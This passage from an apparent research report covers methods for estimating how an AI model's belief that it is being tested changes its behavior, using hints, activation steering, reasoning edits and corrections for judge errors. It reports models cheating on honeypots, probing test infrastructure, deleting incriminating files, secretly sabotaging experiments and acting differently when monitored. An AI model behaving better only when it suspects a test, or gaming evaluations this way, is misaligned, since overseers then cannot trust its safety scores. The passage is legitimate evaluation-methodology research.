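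Researchers can avoid false precision from a weak instrument by testing possible effects one at a time. For each candidate effect, they subtract the belief's supposed contribution from the behavior measured in each run. They check whether the remainder differs between runs with and without the hint. The candidates that leave no clear difference form the confidence interval, which becomes very wide if the hint barely changes the belief.

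A model that suspects a test in nearly every run of a safety experiment poses the same problem as MMLU. Telling the model it is being tested adds little, so researchers would need a hint that makes it believe the situation is real. Such a hint may be hard to write, since telling Donnelly's model that an enterprise customer was using it barely changed how often the sign appeared on MMLU.

### Hints that raise the belief in some runs and lower it in others

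Telling a model that a situation is real may reassure it in some runs and make it suspicious in others, since ordinary users have little reason to say so. The usual reading of the ratio requires *monotonicity*, meaning that the hint never raises the belief in some runs and lowers it in others. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) shows that without some such condition, even a valid instrument may not identify any meaningful average effect.

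The error can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose a hint that the scenario is real removes the belief in 30% of runs, where the belief had lowered misconduct by 5 points, and creates it in another 20%, where it lowers misconduct by 15 points. The belief then becomes 10 points less common, and misconduct falls by 1.5 points. Dividing the change in misconduct by the change in belief gives −1.5 / −0.10 = +15, so the belief seems to increase misconduct, although it reduces misconduct in every run where the hint changed the belief. If the belief had the same effect in all runs, the opposing changes would not bias the estimate.

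An overall fall in the belief can't rule this out. Researchers can run each prompt many times with and without the hint and check whether the belief rises on any of them. In Donnelly's experiment, the statement about an enterprise customer made the sign less common on almost every dataset. On requests wrapped in one jailbreak, the sign's rate rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, but that is only about six more prompts out of 313 and may be chance.

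A belief may also vary in strength. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* extends the method to causes that come in degrees. The ratio is then a weighted average of the effects of successive increases in the belief, with more weight on the increases that the hint produces in more runs.

### What else the sentence tells the model

The assumption that the hint affects behavior only through the belief is called the *exclusion restriction*. It can fail even for a draft lottery, because a man with an unlucky number might have stayed in college to avoid service, and the extra schooling would have changed his earnings. A hint about testing can violate it in more ways, because the hint may also tell the model what is at stake, what it is allowed to do or what the grader wants.

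Some added sentences affect behavior directly, not just through the model's belief that it is being tested. When Kouremetis instructed models not to cheat on hacking challenges, they cheated less often, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the testing infrastructure. Even the mildest instruction explicitly forbade searching the internet for solutions. The shift suggests that the models were responding to the particular rules, because a change in whether they believed they were being tested would not explain it.

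Changes to the scenario can also affect behavior directly, rather than only through the belief. *Propensity Inference* (2026) estimated how about a dozen such changes, including a threat to the AI, oversight of its actions and the amount of filler text, affected the odds that Claude 4.5 models would mention being tested. A threat or oversight would make a poor instrument even if it shifted the belief strongly, because either gives the model a direct reason to act differently. Filler text is more promising because it has no obvious bearing on whether to misbehave, but it might still make the model miss the opportunity for misconduct.

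No published study of evaluation awareness appears to have calculated the ratio. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, comes close. In its Donation Bet task, the researchers added a note to each prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behavior. The note made almost all the models more likely to mention being tested, and it reduced their bias. The study therefore measured both the change in behavior and a sign of the change in belief.

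The paper took the result as evidence that unspoken awareness was probably not causing the bias, because a model that already believed it was being tested should not have reacted to the note. That argument assumes that the note can affect behavior only by changing the model's belief that it is being tested (the exclusion restriction). But a model might already know that it is in a test and still become more careful when it learns that the test concerns its behavior.

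### What the honeypot result requires

In peralice's experiment, adding one line about a benchmark to a honeypot lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, a 27-point drop that is large enough to test these assumptions. The published result does not include how much the line changed the model's belief, so the ratio can't be calculated. As an illustration, we can still work out what the change in belief must have been.

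If the line acted only through the belief, it could change behavior only in runs where it changed the belief. A 27-point drop in cheating would then require the belief to have changed in at least 27% of runs, even if every such run went from cheating to not cheating. The belief's average effect would be −27 divided by the shift in belief. A shift of 27 points implies an effect of −100 points, the largest possible drop, while a shift of 54 points implies −50 and a shift of 100 points implies −27.

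Suppose researchers repeated the experiment with an accurate measure of the belief and found a shift of only 15 points. At least one assumption would be false. Either the line also affected behavior in some other way, or it raised the belief in some runs and lowered it in others, or both. The 27 points are an estimate, so a careful test would allow for sampling error in both the cheating rates and the shift in belief.

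If the line never removes the belief and acts only through it, any run in which Fable 5.2 cheats while believing it is being tested would still involve cheating with the line added. Only 7% of runs with the line involved cheating, so such runs can make up at most 7% of the total. At least 27 of the original 34 percentage points, or about four fifths of the cheating, must therefore have come from runs in which the model did not believe it was being tested. Researchers could check this directly if they could measure the belief in each run.

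Fable 5.1's cheating fell from 57% to 53%, so by the same reasoning, its belief would need to have shifted by only 4 points, which would be much harder to rule out.

If the line may also affect behavior directly, we can calculate only a range for the effect of the belief. The total change equals the direct effect plus the shift in belief times the effect of the belief. Suppose that the line raised the belief by 60 points. With no direct effect, the total change of −27 points gives a belief effect of −27 / 0.60 = −45 points. If the line directly reduced cheating by up to 10 points, the effect of the belief is between −45 and −28 points.

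An allowance of ten points for the direct effect may be too small. Kouremetis's harshest instructions cut cheating by 24.5 points, probably mostly by stating rules. If the benchmark line had a direct effect that large, the belief's effect would be only about −4 points. A single line is much milder than those instructions, but the comparison shows that the estimate depends strongly on the direct effect, which the honeypot experiment did not measure. The error is larger when the hint shifts belief only slightly (a weak instrument), because the method divides any direct effect by the shift in belief. A direct effect of 2 points adds an error of about 3 points if the hint shifts belief by 60 points, and 100 points if it shifts belief by 2 points.

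### Errors in measuring the belief

A detector that misses some of the change in belief can make the estimated effect look larger than it is, because it makes the denominator of the ratio too small. Measurement error often has the opposite effect on estimates. Suppose that a detector flags 80% of runs with the belief and 20% of runs without it, whether or not they contain the hint. When the belief rises from 20% to 60% in the office experiment, the share of flagged runs rises only from 32% to 56%. The ratio becomes −3.6 / 0.24 = −15 points instead of −9. If the researchers instead count remarks about testing, and the model mentions its belief half the time, the estimate is −18 points.

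The measured shift is the true shift multiplied by the difference between the detector's two rates, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Researchers who know these rates can correct the ratio by dividing the measured shift by 0.6. They also need this correction for the honeypot test, where a true shift of 27 points would be measured as about 16. Without it, they might reject correct assumptions.

This correction works only if the hint doesn't change how the detector performs. *Value Leakage* found more signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning than in summaries of it. The correction can handle summaries that leave out a constant share of remarks, but not summaries that are more likely to keep a remark when the prompt mentions an evaluation, because the error then differs between the two groups of runs.

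The hint's wording may also affect a sign of the belief without changing the belief. Suppose the office model repeats "this is a test" in its reasoning whenever the prompt contains the phrase, even when it isn't convinced. The share of runs with such a remark then rises from 10% to 100%, and the ratio is −3.6 / 0.90 = −4 points, less than half the true effect.

The sign in Donnelly's model may have this problem despite its strong response on HarmBench. Some transcripts used in the model's later training had the same statement about capability evaluation in the system prompt, and Donnelly and colleagues kept test transcripts only if the sign appeared in them. The model was therefore trained to produce the sign after those exact words, and it may have learned to connect the sign with them as well as with a belief about its situation.

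The phrase alone doesn't reliably produce the sign. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of runs with the statement. But this result doesn't show how much of the 89-point rise on HarmBench reflects a change in belief. If only half of it does, a ratio based on the sign would be half as large as it should be.

### Comparing several hints

Researchers can look for direct effects by comparing hints that suggest a test in different ways. In the office experiment, implausible email addresses might raise the belief from 20% to 40% and lower misconduct from 8.2% to 6.4%. Dividing the change in misconduct by the change in belief gives −1.8 / 0.20 = −9 points, the same as for "This is a test". A third hint, "This is a test of whether agents follow company rules", might raise the belief to 60% but also remind the model of the rules. If the change in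 belief lowered misconduct to 4.6% and the reminder halved it to 2.3%, the ratio would be −5.9 / 0.40, or about −15 points.

This disagreement suggests that the hint about rules may affect behavior directly. But the ratios could also differ because different hints may change the belief in different runs, and the belief may matter more in some runs than in others. Agreement wouldn't rule out direct effects either. If every hint also made the model more careful, in proportion to how much it raised the belief, the ratios would agree and all be wrong. Researchers should report the ratio for each hint separately, because an average can hide a disagreement. Angrist and Imbens show that the standard way of combining instruments produces a weighted average of their local effects.

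A comparison is more informative if it changes only one part of the sentence. The honeypot line described a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Researchers could compare it with a line about a benchmark that measures running time. If both lines convinced the model equally well that it was being tested, but only the original reduced cheating, the reduction would come from the mention of agent behaviour.

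It also helps to compare a hint that announces a test with one that describes the situation as real. Both would reduce misconduct if they merely made the model more careful. If both reduce misconduct while moving the belief in opposite directions, their ratios have opposite signs, and it would be hard to attribute both effects to the belief. Changing the model's activations could replace the worded hint, though it may have side effects of its own.

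## What happens when the belief is changed inside the model or in its reasoning?

Researchers can change a model's belief that it is being tested without changing the prompt. One method is *steering*, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it writes. The other is to edit the model's written reasoning, by inserting a sentence such as "this looks like a test" or removing one the model wrote, and then let the model continue from there. Both methods avoid adding a hint to the prompt, which might also reveal what the test is for. But both can change more than the belief, and these side effects are harder to notice than the extra meaning of a hint.

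### How steering works

Many steering directions come from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. Let a(x) be the activations at some layer after the model has read the prompt x, and let tᵢ and rᵢ be the test version and the real version of pair i. With n pairs, the direction is

v = (1/n) Σ [a(tᵢ) − a(rᵢ)],  d = v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, so that d has length 1. Averaging over pairs helps to cancel whatever is peculiar to any one of them. While the model writes, researchers replace the activation a with

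a + α × m × d

where m is the average length of activations at that layer and α is the strength. A positive α pushes toward "test" and a negative α toward "real". At α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Heidari and colleagues, who subtract in the opposite order, tried strengths up to 1, where the addition is as long as the activation itself.

Steering is a clean intervention if it changes the model's belief that it is being tested without changing its other beliefs or its abilities. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they compare the result with steering of equal size along a random direction. This control is needed because any strong enough steering can disrupt a model's computation, which may cause it to fail to refuse. If random steering changes behavior just as much, the effect probably has nothing to do with tests. If it doesn't, the strength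 of the steering alone doesn't explain the effect, but the chosen direction may still represent something besides the belief. The same conditions apply to edited reasoning, where the natural control is an inserted sentence of similar length about something else.

### Does steering change the belief?

Heidari and colleagues scored remarks about testing from 0 to 3 and looked for the layer where steering raised the average score most. The largest increase was about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B and 0.2 in OLMo 3 32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and returned empty answers at many settings. Steering toward real use did not reliably reduce remarks, which were already close to zero. The experiment measured only remarks, so steering may have made the model more likely to write about tests without changing its belief about the situation.

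Donnelly and colleagues' model adds a symbol to its answer when it believes it is being tested, which gave them a second sign to check. They steered at six layers with strengths of about 0.1, the best setting they found that did not harm performance. The table compares steering with telling the model whether it was being evaluated.

| Dataset | No change | Steered toward test | Told "evaluation" | Steered toward real use | Told "not an evaluation" |
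|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 94.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 62.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 62.6% | 83.3% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |

Steering moved the sign in the intended direction almost everywhere, but a sentence moved it further. Steering was weakest on MMLU, where the model used the sign on nearly every question and steering removed it from only about 9% of them.

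When used as a probe, this direction predicted the sign no better than guessing, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer. Adding the direction may be like telling the model "you are talking to an evaluator", whether or not the model relies on that direction to recognize tests.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic used steering to find out how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in tests depended on recognizing that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers picked 14 directions they suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable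 theme. The themes included fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text, and living in a simulation or dream. The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

The unsteered model mentioned being tested on more than 80% of 100 honeypot prompts and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Misconduct rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was zero or 1–5%. Steering with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced the remarks less and produced no misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any steering.

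The effect varied between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, it remarked every time that it was being tested, and steering raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, where it made such remarks only 10% of the time, misconduct stayed at zero. An earlier snapshot of the model reacted more strongly to steering, and its misconduct on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably explained some of the improvement over training, but that the model had also improved in ways that did not depend on it.

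The random features make it unlikely that the strength of the steering alone caused the misconduct. However, they are a better control for the other features than for the prompt pairs, because Anthropic gave all the features the same length, while the four prompt-pair directions varied in length. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strengths by hand to make effects as visible as possible. They also excluded transcripts that the steering had garbled, which biases the reported rates if those runs were more or less prone to misconduct than the rest.

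In one honeypot, the model could use a maintenance window to delete files that incriminated it without the deletion being logged. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from an internal direction associated with testing, it deleted the files. The unsteered model may therefore have refused because it believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about the decision, which is unusual for misconduct on these prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have made the model take every action available to it, or may simply have degraded its reasoning.

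Steering shows that a direction can affect behavior when researchers manipulate it, but not that it does so in ordinary runs. To check whether it does, Anthropic examined four of the features in 1,000 unsteered runs of the earlier snapshot. Among runs without a remark about testing, the features' activity predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain only a small part of why some runs involve misconduct and others don't.

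### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using random directions that more closely matched the directions under study. These were built in the same way, from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The steering strength was 0.1, roughly the highest that didn't make the model produce odd output.

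Researchers steered a model away from three directions inside the model. The first came from contrasting agents that recognize a test with agents that don't, the second from contrasting monitored with unmonitored output, and the third from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. In automated audits, the steered model mentioned testing less often and showed moderately more misaligned behavior. Cooperation with misuse increased the most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

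Only one of these directions is strictly about being tested. Monitoring also happens in real use, so a model that becomes less sensitive to monitoring may misbehave more even if its belief about whether it is being tested stays the same.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remarked on testing significantly more often than earlier models did, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

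### Opposite effects in different models

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that removing test awareness made one model more compliant with harmful requests and another less compliant. They trained a probe to separate passages of reasoning that express suspicion of a test from passages that only address the task. They then edited the model's weights rather than its activations, adding a multiple of the probe's direction to each of the 800 weight-matrix rows most closely aligned with it.

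They then gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and the other an obviously made-up one, such as "Test University". The researchers counted a model as complying if it filled in the request to a document tool, so they needed no judge. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Task | Edited away from awareness | Unedited | Edited toward awareness |
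|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Made-up | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Made-up | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Made-up | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

QwQ and the DeepSeek model complied more as their awareness of being tested increased, as they might if they believed that complying had no real consequences. But Qwen3 complied twice as often with real tasks when the edit reduced its awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that awareness had been making it less compliant.

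The last column doesn't fit that explanation well. If the belief restrained Qwen3, strengthening it should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose slightly. The belief could still be strengthened, since the same edit raised the rate of remarks about being tested from 22.9% to 44.7% on a separate set of prompts. Perhaps the two edits affected different beliefs. The edit away from awareness may also have damaged the model's ability to refuse, which is plausible because edits in that direction were up to five times as strong. The comparison is with the unedited model, and testing a random edit of equal size would help settle the question.

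Steering made no significant difference on HarmBench or on the prompts that Abdelnabi and Salem had written to arouse suspicion. In both cases, a judge model decided whether the tested model had carried out the request. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that long, partly compliant answers may have been too hard to judge.

Steering awareness both up and down can expose side effects that a random control would miss. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine kinds of steering on Kimi K2.5. Four were copies of Anthropic's, and only one of these, the contrast between fiction and reality, carried over to Kimi, where it changed both awareness and harmfulness. A new direction moved awareness up and down as intended, but harm fell at every strength. Raising and lowering the belief should normally have opposite effects on harm if the belief is the cause, so the direction probably reduced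 harm in some other way.

### Editing the reasoning

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports an experiment on eight open reasoning models. The researchers inserted remarks about testing where a model had made none, or removed those it had made, and then let the model finish. The distribution of answers shifted only slightly. The researchers concluded that such remarks threaten safety testing less than people had assumed, but they did not study closed models or awareness that a model leaves unstated.

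*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a clearer effect from Apollo Research's work. Removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior, and injecting it reduced such behavior. The two results don't have to conflict, because the models and tasks differ. A remark that hardly affects an answer to a benchmark question might matter more when the model can act covertly.

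Removing a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning may not remove the belief, because the model has still read the prompt that made it suspicious. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write Python type hints (optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds) more often in tests than in real use. They resampled parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no remarks about evaluation. In the main model, a version of Nemotron, type hints were still 7.0 percentage points more common on test prompts than on matching deployment prompts. In a smaller model built on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

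If researchers had edited the Qwen model's reasoning and assumed that this removed the belief, they would have attributed those 65 points to something else. The detector may have missed some veiled remarks, but missed remarks can't easily explain a gap that large.

*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that similar models, by default, put nearly all their awareness into words. Unspoken awareness became significant when researchers told them to answer immediately, without reasoning. This is compatible with Montoya and colleagues' finding, because a model may normally state its belief and still act on it when the statement is removed. A close match between remarks and behavior therefore doesn't show that the remarks cause the behavior. However, researchers trained these models to link type hints to tests. In an ordinary model, the belief might influence behavior mainly through explicit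 reasoning, and removing the remarks would then have a larger effect.

A model's remarks about being tested can also strengthen a change in behavior that they didn't start. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in a model trained to behave differently in tests, steering its recognition that it was being tested changed its behavior more than it changed its remarks. Further experiments suggested that the remarks, once written, reinforced the change in behavior.

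### Do remarks about tests inflate safety scores?

In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) argue that a model's stated belief that it is being tested raises its safety scores. According to the summary in *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about 3–6% of runs on safety benchmarks contained a remark about being tested, and the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those runs than in the others.

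This gap is only a correlation, because no experimenter controlled which runs contained the remarks. Even if the remarks caused the whole gap, they could not inflate a benchmark score by much. At the top of both ranges, removing every remark would lower the overall refusal rate by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. For the inflation to be larger, the belief would have to affect the model's behavior in runs that don't mention it. The results of Montoya and colleagues suggest this is possible, but comparing runs with and without remarks can't measure it.

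OLMo 3.1's extra weeks of reinforcement learning very probably caused the near doubling of remarks, because it shares its base model and training data with OLMo 3. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the additional remarks affected how often the model refused, since the same training could have changed refusals directly. By the same arithmetic, a rise in remarks from 3% to 6% of runs would add only about half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

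The follow-up study tracked the increase across ten checkpoints of that reinforcement learning, with eight runs on each of 444 prompts. Remarks became 2 to 2.5 times as common on Fortress and about 1.5 times as common on average. The refusal gap between runs of the same question also seemed to widen, but it fluctuated a lot.

OLMo's remarks about testing became much rarer during an earlier stage of its training, direct preference optimization. In a sample of the safety prompts, 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones contained such a remark. A reader of the post pointed out that this difference alone should have made the remarks more common. Training presumably reduced them indirectly, through something else about the answers, which may have affected refusals too.

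### Is the belief one variable?

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives a reason to doubt that B is a single belief that is either present or absent, as this report has treated it so far. Qwen3-32B's compliance differed by 24 to 46 points depending on whether it thought the user was testing its ability or its boundaries, and this gap persisted under every kind of steering in the study. Steering could reduce the total number of remarks about being tested without reducing the ones about boundaries. Two interventions that suppress awareness by the same percentage can therefore lead to quite different behavior.

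The invented office experiment shows how this affects a causal estimate. With the threat, 800 of 1,000 runs contain the belief, and 2% of those contain misconduct. Suppose that in 600 of the 800 runs, the model thinks someone is testing its boundaries and never misbehaves. In the other 200, it thinks someone is testing its ability to finish tasks and misbehaves 8% of the time. That gives 16 cases of misconduct in 800 runs, the same 2%. Without either belief, the model misbehaves 20% of the time.

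One steering direction removes the belief from 200 of the boundary runs, which adds 40 cases of misconduct and raises the overall rate from 5.6% to 9.6%. Another removes it from the 200 ability runs, which adds 24 cases and raises the rate from 5.6% to 8.0%. Each direction reduces the share of runs with the belief from 80% to 60%. Dividing the change in misconduct by the change in belief gives the belief's estimated effect on misconduct, which is −20 percentage points for the first direction and −12 for the second. Both estimates are correct, but they differ because each direction removes a different belief.

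The calculation breaks down completely if an intervention replaces one belief with the other. If 200 boundary runs become ability runs, the model still believes it is being tested in 80% of runs, yet misconduct rises to 7.2%. A researcher who records only whether the model suspects a test would see behavior change while the belief stayed the same. In general,

change in behavior = Σ (change in the share of runs with belief k) × (average effect of belief k in those runs) + direct effects

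where the sum covers every belief that the intervention changes, as long as no run holds two of them at once. A single measured belief is not enough to work out the separate terms.

Some of those beliefs may have nothing to do with tests. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions for Sonnet 4.5 combined evaluation awareness with something about good or bad conduct. It thought this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seemed to refer to ethics. But the contrast between fiction and reality did not refer to ethics either, and in Kimi it changed harmfulness along with awareness. Fiction also differs from a test, since real users ask models to write stories.

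Suppose a steering direction removes the belief that it is a test from every office run, but also makes the model less careful, which multiplies misconduct by 1.4. In runs with the threat, misconduct rises by 22.4 percentage points, from 5.6% to 28%. Removing the belief would alone have raised it to 20%, so 14.4 points of the increase come from removing the belief and 8 from the model being less careful.

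To measure the threat's effect on a model that believes the situation is real, researchers can steer the model in both arms and compare the results. Suppose steering without side effects would give misconduct rates of 20% with the threat and 10% without it, a difference of 10 points. If steering also makes the model less careful, and this adds 8 points to both rates, they become 28% and 18%, and the difference is still correct. But if it multiplies both rates by 1.4, they become 28% and 14%, which overstates the threat's effect by 4 points. Steering along a random direction of equal size probably wouldn't reveal this error, because the loss of care comes from what the original direction represents, not its size. Steering along a direction for carelessness unrelated to tests would be a more informative control.

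## Can imperfect measurements be used to correct for the belief?

Researchers who can't cleanly change a model's belief that it is being tested can try to remove the belief's influence afterwards, using whatever signs of it they have. Often they set aside the transcripts in which the model says it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that secretly changed code or helped conceal fraud in simulated workplaces in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They chose their main case studies from runs in which the model did not say it was in an evaluation, and they acknowledge that this selection is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

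One of their scenarios shows how little such a split can reveal. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent at an AI company, secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Dropping the 12 runs changes the rate only from 55% to 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the remaining 8 is about 22% to 78%.

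In the invented office experiment, suppose an AI judge flags 40% of the runs in which the model believes it is being tested and 5% of the runs in which it doesn't. Some of the counts below are fractions because they are averages.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged runs | 120 | 330 |
| Runs with misconduct | 82 | 56 |
| Flagged runs with misconduct | 4.8 | 8.4 |
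| Misconduct rate in unflagged runs | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Misconduct rate in flagged runs | 4.0% | 2.5% |

If the researchers drop the flagged runs, the threat seems to lower misconduct by 1.7 percentage points, although it actually doubles misconduct. Adjusting for the flag instead, by comparing flagged runs with flagged runs and unflagged with unflagged and then averaging, gives nearly the same result, −1.6 points. The judge misses the belief so often that 480 of the 670 unflagged runs with the threat still contain it, compared with 120 of the 880 unflagged runs without the threat.

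Even if the judge classified 90% of both kinds of run correctly, the threat's effect estimated from the unflagged runs would be 4.7 points, less than half the true 10. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) similarly warn social scientists who use AI to label texts that labels that are right more than 90% of the time can still bias an analysis that uses them.

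### Correcting with known error rates

If the researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the flags to the belief. Let n be the number of runs without the belief and m the number of those that contain misconduct. With the threat, the table gives two equations:

330 = 0.40 × (1,000 − n) + 0.05 × n

8.4 = 0.40 × (56 − m) + 0.05 × m

The solution is n = 200 and m = 40, so the model misbehaves in 20% of the runs in which it lacks the belief. Without the threat, the left-hand sides are 120 and 4.8, and 82 replaces 56. The solution is then n = 800 and m = 80, so the rate is 10%. The controlled direct effect is the difference between the two rates, +10 percentage points.

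The equation for n is a form of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for results that rest on an AI judge. Its usual form uses the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of runs with the belief that it flags, here 0.40) and *specificity* (the share of runs without the belief that it leaves unflagged, here 0.95):

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

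With the threat, this gives (0.33 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.35 = 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Even at 0.35, the correction makes the estimate considerably less precise. With 2,000 runs and error rates known exactly, the 95% interval for the threat's effect would be about −1 to +21 points. If the researchers could observe the belief directly, it would be about +4 to +16 points.

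The two error rates don't matter equally here. Dividing m by n gives

misconduct without the belief = (0.40 × runs with misconduct − flagged runs with misconduct) / (0.40 × all runs − flagged runs)

which is 14 / 70 = 20% with the threat. The 5% rate of false flags has dropped out, but the sensitivity remains and matters a great deal. Researchers who took it to be 50% would estimate an effect of only 2 points, and those who took it to be 35% would estimate 46. They would at least get the sign right with any value between 33% and about 61%.

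Sensitivity is also the harder rate to measure, because doing so requires runs known to contain the belief. Researchers usually have people label a sample, but people can't see what a model believed. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its belief with a symbol, which provides labels of a kind, but only for that model. Applying rates measured on one model to another assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on both, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. This assumption is unlikely to hold here, because models differ in how readily they write down a suspicion.

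Even for a single model, sensitivity depends on which text the judge reads. In *Value Leakage*, a judge found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries. It found weak signs in 53% and 29%, respectively. A sensitivity measured on raw reasoning would therefore be far too high for the summaries that outside researchers often have to use.

The correction does not help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI judges that check transaction agents, notes that a judge's flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless independent data are available.

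### When the errors depend on the behavior

The equations also assume that the judge is equally accurate in runs with and without misconduct. This is doubtful, because the judge reads the same reasoning that led to the behavior. A model planning misconduct may write about whether anyone will notice, and the judge may mistake this for suspicion of a test. Suppose the judge flags 20% of misconduct runs that lack the belief, instead of 5%. The correction then gives 12.5% misconduct with the threat and 6.0% without it, so the estimated effect falls from 10 points to 6.5.

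Errors can also occur in the opposite direction. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from a direction associated with testing, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the decision. A judge would find nothing to flag in such a run. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing the judge only what the model wrote before it could misbehave, although a plan may already have influenced that text.

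### Using a second sign when the error rates are unknown

*Proximal causal inference* uses a second imperfect sign of the hidden variable instead of known error rates. Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that researchers can sometimes use two independent signs to work out the error rates, and from those the causal effect. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) showed that researchers can find the effect without learning the error rates.

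The method suits the second version of the office experiment, in which the belief is a confounder. The model already held the belief in 80% of the 1,000 runs where it read the memo about its replacement, and in 20% of the other 1,000. The raw difference in misconduct is −2.6 points, but the true average effect of reading the memo is +5.5 points.

Suppose the researchers have two signs of the belief, both from before the model opens its mailbox. For V1, they save a copy of the run at that point and ask the copy whether it is in a test. It answers yes in 60% of runs with the belief and 10% of runs without it. V2 is whether the judge flags a remark in the reasoning up to that point, which happens, as before, in 40% of runs with the belief and 5% of runs without it. The researchers don't know any of these rates and see only the following.

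| Read the memo | Copy's answer (V1) | Remark flagged (V2) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Test | 38.6% | 2.72% |
| Yes | Not a test | 27.4% | 8.48% |
| No | Test | 26.0% | 4.60% |
| No | Not a test | 8.5% | 9.10% |

They look for a function h, called a *bridge*, that gives each value of V2 a number such that the average of these numbers matches the misconduct rate in every row:

E[Y | a, v1] = Σ h(v2, a) × P(v2 | a, v1), summing over v2

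For the runs that read the memo, this means solving

2.72 = 0.386 × h(1, 1) + 0.614 × h(0, 1)

8.48 = 0.274 × h(1, 1) + 0.726 × h(0, 1)

which gives h(0, 1) = 22.57 and h(1, 1) = −28.86. These are not misconduct rates, as the negative number makes clear, and only their averages mean anything. The last step averages them over all 2,000 runs, whether or not the model read the memo:

E[Y(a)] = Σ h(v2, a) × P(v2), summing over v2

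The judge flags a remark in 22.5% of all runs, so misconduct would be 0.775 × 22.57 − 0.225 × 28.86 = 11.0% if the model read the memo in every run. The same steps give 5.5% if it never read the memo. The difference, +5.5 points, is the correct answer.

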